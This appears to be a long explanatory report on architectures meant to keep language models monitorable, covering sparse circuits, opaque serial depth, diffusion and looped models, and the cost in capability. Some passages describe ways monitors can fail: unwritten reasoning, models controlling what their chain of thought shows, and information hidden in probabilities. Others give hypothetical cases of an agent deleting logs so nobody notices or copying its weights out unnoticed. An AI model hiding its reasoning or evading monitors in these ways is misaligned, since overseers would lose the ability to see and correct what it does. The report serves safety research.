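### Separate streams for tokens and context

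The late-fusion transformer separates two kinds of information within the hidden state. In an ordinary transformer, information about the token soon mixes with information about its context. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, keep the two apart until the output. The token stream T holds the embedding and never changes. The context stream C starts at zero, and each layer updates it:

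C(new) = C(old) + attention(T) + feed-forward(T + C)

The attention part copies information only from token streams, and the output step scores the next token from T + C.

Kerce and Fox compared small models with six layers of six attention heads, trained on children's stories. They used sentences such as "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it" and swapped the order of the two objects. For each head, they measured how much its attention to the correct object depended on whether that object came first or second. In the last two layers, the highest score for any head was 0.276 in the late-fusion model and 0.058 in a standard transformer, so the effect of word order remained easy to find in particular heads of the late-fusion model.

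Suppressing those heads also had a smaller side effect in the late-fusion model. Weakening the most order-dependent heads reduced that model's preference for the sensible object by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for the standard model. In a test with only 29 examples, the best single head identified what a pronoun referred to about equally often in both models, 48.3% and 46.9% of the time.

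| Model in Kerce and Fox's tests | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2 million | 1.811 |
| Fixed token stream only | 21.2 million | 1.840 |
| Late fusion (heads also kept separate) | 18.5 million | 1.906 |
| Feed-forward parts separated too | 13.4 million | 2.102 |

Fixing the token stream raised the loss by 1.6%. Late fusion raised it by about 5%, though some of that increase may come from having fewer parameters. A related design in Kerce and Fox's *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) had an 8% higher loss when its heads couldn't exchange information and 2.5% higher when they could exchange a little.

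The token stream is of no use to a monitor, because it contains only the tokens, which the monitor can already read. The information the monitor lacks is in the context stream, and nothing in the design gives the numbers there separate meanings. The restriction on attention is more promising. Each head can copy only from fixed token vectors, so a log of its attention weights shows which tokens it drew on. The model also can't copy a conclusion directly from one position to another, and the conclusion can affect later positions at most by changing their attention weights. Kerce and Fox did not test whether the restriction helps to detect any kind of misbehaviour.

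### Removing most of the connections

An MoE model skips whole experts, but within each expert nearly every neuron still connects to every number in the hidden state. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most individual connections are missing. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually lowered the share, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

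Researchers measured how sparsity affects circuit size on 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it while everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and the channels through which attention reads and writes, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

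One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The researchers traced the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text.
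3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

Removing only the few nodes in a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the model uses those nodes to do the task.

A traced circuit can also reveal when a model will fail. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers correctly predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model close too few brackets. Such lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A monitor's developer could use this kind of knowledge to predict, before deployment, which inputs would cause missed detections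 or false alarms.

### The efficiency penalty and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce the extra compute but are unlikely ever to eliminate it. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both problems.

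Other follow-up work has examined what the surviving parts mean. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cautions that researchers who extract or compare circuits differently can reach different conclusions.

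Because sparse models take a lot of compute, OpenAI's researchers also tried using them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small "bridges" that convert each model's hidden states into the other's before every attention and feed-forward layer. They trained the sparse model and bridges to reproduce the dense model's original output even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

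They then changed a node in the sparse model from "double quote" to "single quote" and translated the change into the dense model's hidden state. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment with lines of code that should end in a colon worked less well. Both experiments used models with four layers, so much work remains before the method could be used in a commercial system.

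The researchers suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow subject such as deception, which would take less compute than explaining everything. A monitor could then watch a small circuit in the sparse model while users continued to use the dense one. But the sparse model would no longer produce the output, so this would be a post-hoc method. If the translation failed on unfamiliar inputs, the circuit could look harmless while the dense model did something else.

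### When the same work happens elsewhere

Researchers label a module by the text it was trained on and a circuit by the examples they used to find it. The network can still perform the same computation outside the labeled module or circuit.

Roland and colleagues trained a small model with a labelled module for stories about deadlines, then switched the module off. The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines did as well as the ordinary model after 65% of its training, so most of this ability must have come from other stories. A monitor that watched only the module could miss the model applying what it had learned from those other stories. In tests with virology and other dangerous subjects, the researchers also trained the core weights on half of the batches about those subjects, because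 stricter separation makes the model worse at them.

A prompt can also supply the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, and an agent with web access could look up the information. Watts and Sokol suggest that a model could also combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous one. They expect a model trained on the dangerous subject to use the module for that subject anyway, because that would be easier than working around it.

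The weight-sparse models have a similar problem. Some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit respond to other things in ordinary code, so a name that fits a node's role in the task may be wrong elsewhere. Researchers also need examples of a behaviour before they can find its circuit, and the circuit they find may not cover other ways the model produces that behaviour.

Further training could make monitoring less reliable by moving a capability out of its module. Watts and Sokol propose to test this by penalising a model for using a labelled expert and checking whether the capability disappears or reappears in other weights. If it reappears, the monitor would show an inactive module even though the model remained as capable as before.

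## Limiting how much a model can reason without writing it down

Modules and sparse circuits are meant to make the inside of a network easier to read. Another approach is to leave the inside hard to read but limit how much a model can work out there before it has to write something people can understand.

### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring because a standard transformer can return results to its lower layers only by writing tokens. If a task takes more consecutive steps than fit into one forward pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. So if the most dangerous tasks require that many steps, and people can understand what the model writes, a monitor can see at least part of a plan before the model carries it out.

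They distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. For example, an agent might write "I'll delete the logs so nobody notices" before a command that it could have chosen in a single pass. This habit helps monitors, but training could remove it without making the model less capable. Training is less likely to remove necessary written reasoning, because the model would fail at the task without it.

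The argument is weaker if the most serious harms don't require difficult reasoning, a question Korbak and colleagues leave open. A model would probably need a lot of planning to copy its own weights to an outside computer unnoticed, but an agent with access to a company's database could destroy the database with one command.

Even when a model needs to reason in writing to reach an answer, the text can also fail to show what influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with hints. With two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, the monitor missed the hint's influence in some cases where the model gave the hinted answer only when it could reason in writing. The usual explanation for such misses, that the model had already settled on the hinted answer internally and then wrote a justification for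 it, does not fit these cases.

### Counting the steps between readable points

A developer who uses the necessity argument to choose an architecture needs to know how much reasoning a model can do between writing one token and the next. The number of layers is a rough guide, but "layer" has no exact definition, and some layers do more consecutive work than others. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

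They describe a network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations (gates) joined by wires that each carry one number. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs work in parallel, so a billion independent multiplications have a depth of 1. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because gates can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. For 4,096 numbers, this takes 12 levels.

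Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 levels.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by its weights (1 level), adds the results (2 levels) and applies ReLU (1 level), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 level) and adds the results (2 levels), which makes 3.

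depth = 2 + 4 + 3 = 9

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the model's computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as the prompt or a written token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 forward passes in a row, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass.

Strictly, the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition also limits the circuit's size, since otherwise an enormous table of every possible input and its output would make any network look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper limits. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand

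depth = 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 8,754, and halving the context would remove only 16 levels. The versions with 1 and 27 billion parameters have depths of 4,490 and 11,662, so a model 27 times as large is only 2.6 times as deep.

### How depth grows in other designs

Other architectures can be far deeper. The next table gives the growth rates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived, where L is the number of layers, D the size of the hidden states, T the number of tokens and K the number of unreadable reasoning steps. The last column applies them to a model with L = 50, D = 4,096, T = 65,536 and K = 10,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

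| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,400 |
| Text diffusion with readable intermediate tokens | L × (log T + log D) | 1,400 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 787,000 |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) | 14,000,000 |
| Unreadable memory that persists between tasks | No limit in terms of L, T and D | – |

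A recurrent network carries a hidden summary from each token to the next, so a chain of unreadable computation can run through the whole text. An agent with an unreadable memory could extend that chain indefinitely by saving its hidden states at the end of each task and continuing from them in the next.

The figure for recurrent networks is too pessimistic for some popular designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that Mamba, a recurrent language model design, is only moderately deeper than a transformer. Mamba updates its summary s with a rule of the form

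s(new) = A × s(old) + b

where A and b depend on the current token. Two updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same form, so a circuit can combine them in pairs, just as it adds numbers in pairs. The 65,536 updates in the example then take about 16 rounds. A recurrent network with a nonlinear update generally has no such shortcut.

### Whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower

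Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates an upper limit on a model's depth from its code within seconds. For Gemma 3 12B, the limit is 11,268, about 29% higher than the figure calculated by hand. For an MoE model with 11 billion active parameters, it is 4,096, and the researchers conclude that MoE models are probably shallower than dense ones.

Most of this difference comes from the number of layers. The MoE model has 28 and Gemma 3 12B has 48. At Gemma's average of about 235 levels per layer, 28 layers would have a depth of about 6,570, so the difference in layer count accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap.

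The calculation also gave the MoE model a context of only 512 tokens. In the Gemma layers that attend to the whole text, each doubling of the context adds two levels. If the same is true of the MoE model, matching Gemma's 131,072 tokens would add 448 levels (28 layers × 2 levels × 8 doublings). Gemma's wider hidden states and extra normalisation steps could account for some of the remaining gap of about 2,000 levels. Gemma 3 1B, a dense model with 26 layers, scores 5,728 on the same program, much closer to the MoE model's figure.

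Routing itself should save almost no depth. Adding up the contributions of 8,192 neurons in a dense layer takes 13 levels. If an MoE layer divides the same neurons among eight active experts, each expert adds up 1,024 contributions in 10 levels, and combining the eight results takes 3 more, for the same total of 13. The router's own calculations can only add to this.

Among the newer Gemma 4 models, the MoE model is deeper than the dense one. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same program in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and got depths of 21,235 for an MoE model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for a dense model with 31 billion. MoE could still lower depth indirectly if developers add experts instead of layers.

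### Looped transformers and latent chains of thought

A looped transformer sends each token's hidden state through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model. The hidden state passes through the same 22 layers twice, so the model does 44 layers' worth of computation per token with the weights of 22. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. In some designs, a small trained function determines after each loop whether to stop, so that harder tokens can get more computation.

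Looping multiplies a model's opaque serial depth by the number of loops. A model that makes two passes through 60 layers is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers, but a developer can go from two loops to twenty without adding any weights.

How a looped model stores attention values also affects how much it can reason without writing it down. Each layer stores values for every token so that later tokens can attend to them, and looped models normally keep a separate set for each loop. If the first loop at a new token could instead read what the last loop stored for the previous token, results could return to the lower layers without becoming text, and the depth of unwritten reasoning would grow with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues warn that one published looped design includes an option to share stored values between depths. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing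 them between the model's two passes, but it performed worse, so the released version keeps them separate.

A latent chain of thought removes the written tokens. In COCONUT, a design from Meta, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and can repeat this many times before writing anything. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can carry up to 65,536 bits. A thousand latent steps make the model a thousand times as deep as a single pass. In a looped transformer, the unwritten reasoning normally ends at the next written token, but a latent chain of thought can be as long as a written one.

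Some designs, such as the full-bandwidth transformer, still write ordinary tokens but pass hidden states along with them. The chain of thought might then look normal to a monitor but leave out much of the reasoning.

### A standard that developers can apply before training

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what those points contain, or considering what training has rewarded the model for producing there. A developer can do such tests only after training the model. Sheffield and colleagues, who worked on this at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, propose a stricter standard that avoids the problem. A point counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

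- Pretraining taught the model to produce text there, or something else that people understand, such as code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from this pretraining, apart from a few special markers with known meanings.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat these tokens as a different kind of data.

Training also must not send gradients back through the tokens, because this would turn them into whatever is most useful to the next layer, whether or not people could still read it.

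Sheffield and colleagues call such points natural-language-rooted, and the longest path between them NLS depth. All the conditions concern the architecture, the training plan or the intended use, so a developer can work out NLS depth before paying for any training. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

NLS depth = L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the size of the hidden states, S is the number of tokens in the context, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a context of about a million tokens has an NLS depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the size of the hidden states adds 240, and doubling the context adds 60. Looping all the layers twice doubles the figure to 10,680, and a latent chain of thought with 1,000 steps raises it to 5.34 million. No open model with a written chain of thought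 exceeds 17,000.

These figures are meaningful only when compared with others calculated the same way. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so their circuits need fewer levels. By their count, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B have a combined depth of at most 1,922, while DeepMind's hand calculation gave 4,490 for the whole model.

The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer uses something like Anthropic's natural language autoencoder to turn a hidden state into text after each pass and back into a hidden state before the next. Every path would then go through text, but training would have shaped that text to carry the hidden state, regardless of what the words seemed to mean.

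NLS depth doesn't account for how ordinary further training changes the text. A chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish or a developer has trained it to look harmless. NLS depth also stays the same if a developer trains a model to do several written steps in a single pass, although less of the reasoning then appears in the text. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because nobody can predict these effects before training, and they recommend measuring monitorability as well.

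They acknowledge other faults in the measure too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high score because of a long series of operations that do very little computation. And once models are deeply recurrent, the measure doesn't reflect whether they communicate with each other in text or in hidden states, which would matter a lot for monitoring.

### What DiffusionGemma passes between its steps

The choice of readable points can matter a great deal, as with DiffusionGemma, an open text diffusion model from Google DeepMind adapted from the Gemma 4 MoE model. It starts with a block of random tokens and improves the whole block over up to 48 steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, it predicts a token for every position, keeps those predicted with fairly high confidence and replaces the others with random ones.

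The tokens are readable, but the model also passes a vector for each position to the next step. This vector is the average of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If "delete" and "move" are both likely, the vector can carry both options while the block shows only one.

If people can't read these vectors, an unreadable path can run through all 48 steps, and Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, the depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The higher figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 of the 48 steps.

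To find out which figure is more appropriate, they limited what the vectors could contain. They kept only the tokens the model gave a probability above 3% and flattened the probabilities of the others. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. In conversations with users, more than 85% of the kept tokens were easy to explain, even in the first steps, because they matched the token the model finally wrote at that position or one nearby, or had a similar meaning.

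This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma relies mostly on readable guesses. However, the kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, and a model could use small differences, such as 0.41 versus 0.43, to carry other information, much like leakage in concept bottlenecks. Rounding the probabilities would test whether DiffusionGemma does this.

Under Redwood's standard, DiffusionGemma has a high NLS depth regardless of what the experiment found, because pretraining on text doesn't give a blend of embeddings a meaning. A diffusion model that passed on only tokens would have a low NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues think studies of hidden states are unlikely to fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expect them to become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues caution that their results depend on details of DiffusionGemma's design and training. A developer has to decide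 whether to rule out designs that pass on blends of embeddings in advance, or to build them and hope that the blends turn out to be readable.

Readable steps can still be hard to follow. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. It first wrote 9, worked out the reasoning later in the block, and then correctly changed the answer to 8. Someone who saw only the finished text would assume that the model arrived at 8 before writing the reasoning.

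In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In a successful run, it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text lacked a token that the model had used in its reasoning. A monitor of a diffusion model should therefore read the intermediate blocks too, which might mean reading 12 to 16 times as much text.

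### Whether depth predicts monitorability

Engels and colleagues also ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the monitorability tests of Guan and colleagues, which use the g-mean2 score. The two models did about equally well, even though DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep by the stricter count. But DiffusionGemma writes a long answer in many blocks, finishing each before it starts the next, which means much of its reasoning still passes through finished text. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved in the one test that looked for misconduct, so the comparison doesn't cover misconduct, which monitors of agents most need to detect.

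Looped models provide a more direct test. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested these models on eight tasks from the MonitorBench benchmark. In stress tests, more loops made monitoring less reliable on some logic, science and engineering tasks that included a cue to the answer. Other tasks showed weaker or different trends, and the looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

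The comparison at similar depth provides little evidence, because the theory predicts no difference there. The comparison at similar size counts against a simple rule that every extra loop makes a model harder to monitor. But it doesn't refute the necessity argument, because the tasks may have been too easy. If both models can solve a problem in a single pass, both write out their reasoning without needing to, so a difference in depth may not affect how easy they are to monitor.

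Depth should matter most for problems that a deeper model can solve without writing out its reasoning and a shallower one can't. Researchers could look for such problems by running one looped model with different numbers of loops. If the model can solve a set of problems without writing at four loops but not at one, they could then let it write out its reasoning at both settings and compare how well a monitor detects misconduct. Until someone does this, there is better evidence that depth limits what a model could hide than that it predicts what the model will hide.

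### Better pretraining also increases unwritten reasoning

A model can get better at unwritten reasoning without getting deeper. In OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle, Pachocki and colleagues used two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and its controllability, or ability to change what its chain of thought shows. OpenAI had studied controllability earlier in 2026 because a model that can disguise its reasoning when it knows that someone is watching could make monitors less reliable.

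Lower perplexity after pretraining improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did the architectural changes above. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect the chain of thought to become a less reliable guide as models become more intelligent.

Perplexity plausibly matters because pretraining lowers it by teaching the model to predict each token in a single pass. People often write down a conclusion without the steps that led to it. To predict the conclusion, the model has to do those steps internally or find a shortcut.

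A model can do more work within a fixed depth if it learns faster methods. Adding up 64 numbers one at a time takes 63 consecutive steps, but adding them in pairs takes only 6. A model that learns to add in pairs can add longer lists without writing anything down, even though its architecture hasn't changed. With thousands of levels available in one pass, there may be a lot of room for such improvements.

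Perplexity has recently been falling much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published figures for OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed these figures for 13 models, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

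Depth seems to have changed much less. Open models have become only slightly deeper in recent years, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

draganover (2026) argues in a December forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, that lower perplexity consistently makes models more capable without a chain of thought, and that changes such as looping can add to the effect. The evidence is mainly a correlation across models. Newer models differ from older ones in size, data and architecture as well as perplexity, so the correlation can't show how much each contributes. It is still evidence against relying on architecture alone to preserve monitorability.

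The UK AI Security Institute's report from the same month, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, describes the same trend in frontier models, which increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

A cap on depth would therefore not be enough. It could prevent the thousandfold jump that a latent chain of thought allows, but models would fit more reasoning under the cap as pretraining improved. A developer would also have to test how well each new model can reason without writing it down, and might need to lower the cap over time.

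### Ending easy forward passes early

Early exit is one way to reduce unwritten reasoning further. The model gets an output step at several of its layers, and if it can already predict the next token confidently at layer 20 of 60, it writes the token and skips the other 40 layers. Training would reward the model for using fewer layers. The model would then have to use several tokens for reasoning it can no longer do within one pass, and a monitor can read those tokens.

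If 70% of tokens exit at layer 20 and the others use all 60 layers, the average depth falls to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 layers. Opaque serial depth doesn't change, because it measures the longest path and some tokens still use every layer. Those are also the hardest tokens, where unwritten reasoning seems most likely. Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting how depth varies in use as well as its maximum, which would at least show the effect of early exit.

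Early exit might still help by removing spare computation. While a model writes an easy word such as "the", its upper layers can compute something else, and later tokens can access the result through attention. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that recent models solve more mathematics problems without a chain of thought when they first process meaningless filler tokens. If easy tokens exited early, the model could do less of this hidden computation.

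Early exit works only if the software actually skips the remaining layers. Raschka notes that although Ouro can choose which loop supplies its output, the released code runs all four loops before choosing. If an early-exit model also ran every layer and stored the results, it could still use them when computing later tokens.

The exit layer would also give a monitor a new signal, a number from 1 to 60 that takes only 6 bits per token and shows where the model needed more computation than usual. An agent that used all 60 layers on a routine file name might deserve a closer look. But a difficult bug would also use many layers, so a developer would have to measure how often legitimate work triggers the alarm. Rewarding early exits could also teach the model to write in abbreviations that people can't follow, so a fair test would compare monitors' error rates with and without early exit, not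 just the length of the chains of thought.

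## What readable architectures cost in capability

Named concepts, separate modules and limits on reasoning that the model doesn't write out all restrict how a model can use its training. Researchers report the effect in different units, such as perplexity, exam scores, parameters or operations per token. A developer comparing designs needs a common unit, and training compute is the most useful one. Each design can then be rated by how many times as much training compute it needs to match an unconstrained model.

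### Converting a worse loss into extra compute

A language model's loss never reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers call this floor the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. In many experiments, the reducible loss falls as a power of the training compute C:

reducible loss = a × C^(−γ)

where a and γ are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. If a constrained model's reducible loss is r times that of an ordinary model with the same compute, then

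compute-equivalent cost = r^(1/γ)

If γ is 0.05, for example, then 1/γ is 20. Making up for a reducible loss that is 1% higher takes 1.01^20, or about 1.22, times the compute. Making up for one that is 10% higher takes 1.1^20, or nearly 7, times the compute. A difference that looks negligible on a loss curve can therefore take a lot of extra compute to close.

The extra compute needed to offset a worse loss depends heavily on γ, the exponent in the power law relating reducible loss to compute. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, measured a γ of 0.237 for ordinary MoE models. At that value, offsetting a 1% increase in reducible loss takes about 4% more compute, and offsetting a 10% increase takes about 50% more.

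Published exponents differ partly because researchers treat the floor differently. Some fit the total loss without subtracting a floor, which gives a smaller exponent. Combining an exponent fitted to one kind of loss with a gap measured as a fraction of the other gives a meaningless answer. For example, if the total loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, a rise of 0.01 is 0.5% of the total loss but 2% of the reducible loss.

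It is safer to train both designs at many compute budgets, fit a curve to each, and read off how much compute the ordinary design needs to reach the same loss. *SMELT* did this with 24 long training runs, each measured at six points. Most teams behind readable architectures have trained far fewer models, so their results have to be converted into an equivalent amount of compute.

### Fixed costs and growing costs

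If two designs have the same loss floor and the same exponent γ and differ only in the coefficient a, the less efficient design needs the same percentage of extra compute to match the other at every scale. For example, if it needs 20% more compute in a small test, it will also need 20% more in a large model.

If the constrained design has a lower γ, it falls further behind as compute grows. Suppose an ordinary model has γ = 0.05, a constrained one has γ = 0.045, and the two are equally good at some small compute budget. Given 10,000 times that budget, the constrained model is only as good as an ordinary model with 10,000^0.9, or about 4,000, times the budget. It then needs 2.5 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same quality, because of a difference in exponents that a small study could easily miss. A higher floor would be worse still, since beyond some point no amount of compute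 would let the constrained model match the ordinary one.

### What shifts in Steerling's scaling study

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, tried to find out which kind of capability penalty a concept bottleneck imposes. They compared four families of models, which were left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the bottleneck. For each family, they set four compute budgets, trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, and estimated the lowest loss achievable at that budget. They then fitted a power law to each family's four estimates without subtracting a loss floor, and estimated the floor in a separate fit.

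| Family in the Steerling study | Exponent of the total loss | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.060 | 1.857 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 1.942 |

The concept module shifts the exponent, so its effect on loss changes with scale, though the paper describes the result as a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. With each tenfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss relative to the ordinary models falls by about 2% in the left-to-right pair and 4% in the diffusion pair. If the lines continued, the concept models would eventually predict text better than models without the module.

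Madsen and colleagues don't expect that. They attribute the steeper exponents to the concept library, which stays the same size as the model grows. The concept module holds 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling, and it would hold less than 1% in a frontier model. By their formula for compute, it takes about two thirds of the operations in the smallest model and about 3% in Steerling. The small concept models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look faster than it is. The estimated floors are no more reliable than the exponents. There is no obvious reason why naming concepts should make text more predictable, and the 90% interval for the left-to-right concept model's floor runs from about 0.5 to 1.6.

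The study gives good evidence that one part of the capability loss, the overhead of a fixed library, shrinks as models grow. The other part, which comes from training the model to send its predictions through concepts, could stay fixed or grow, and the study covers too narrow a range of compute to tell. The paper reports a range of three orders of magnitude, but its listed budgets run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used about 250 times the largest budget.

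Steerling's loss was 2.72, while the better of two extrapolations from the small models predicted 2.61. At the diffusion families' scaling exponents, that gap is equivalent to roughly a twofold difference in compute. The concept module may not be the cause, because Steerling also trained on a different mixture of text and, late in its main training run, had more of the text hidden from it than the small models did on average. Still, the error is large enough that the module could carry a sizeable penalty that grows with scale.

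The overhead could also stop shrinking if the list of concepts grew, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions. With the present design, handling a million named concepts in a model of Steerling's size would take roughly as much computation as its 32 transformer layers combined.

A stricter bottleneck would reduce capability more. In tests with 1.5-billion-parameter models, Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder, the part of the hidden state that neither named nor unnamed concepts explain. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing.

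### Steerling's benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues also compared the finished model, Steerling, with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, about 11% lower than the others' average of 57.8%. It beat two older models, Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but scored far below the best, OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

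None of the seven tests involves writing code, which is an important gap in the comparison because coding agents are among the systems that most need monitors. Steerling solved 8.5% and 11.0% of the tasks on two coding tests that the paper reports separately. Madsen and colleagues attribute its early weakness in mathematics and code to a shortage of such text in the main training run. Later training on more of it helped mathematics much more than code.

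The deficit was larger after training to follow instructions. Steerling then averaged 33.6% on six tests, about 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five other models.

These comparisons can't isolate how much the concept module reduces capability, because the models also differ in data, training and compute. The most similar model is LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model without named concepts. It averaged 61.8% before instruction training and 54.7% after, but it too used more compute than Steerling. Comparing Steerling with a version trained on the same text without the module would give a much clearer answer.

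Guide Labs offers Steerling to customers through a product called Clarity, so it benefits commercially if the loss in capability is small. Steerling has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The results show that a general language model can have a concept module and still be reasonably capable, but they don't support an estimate of how much extra compute would make up for the lost capability.

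### What looped transformers save

Limits on opaque serial depth have a different kind of drawback, since a developer who adopts one gives up designs that might produce a better model. The best measurements of this tradeoff are for looped transformers.

Two looped models from 2025, Huginn and Ouro, attracted attention by matching much larger models on reasoning tests. According to the review in *SMELT*, the comparisons held the number of stored parameters fixed and let the looped models use more compute. A model that runs 12 layers twice stores half the weights of a 24-layer model, but needs about as many operations and as much memory for attention values. Several groups have since tried to separate the benefit of looping from the benefit of extra compute.

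Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared dense models that all ran 20 layers per token. The looped ones reused some of those layers, so they had fewer parameters. The results fit a simple rule:

effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters used r times

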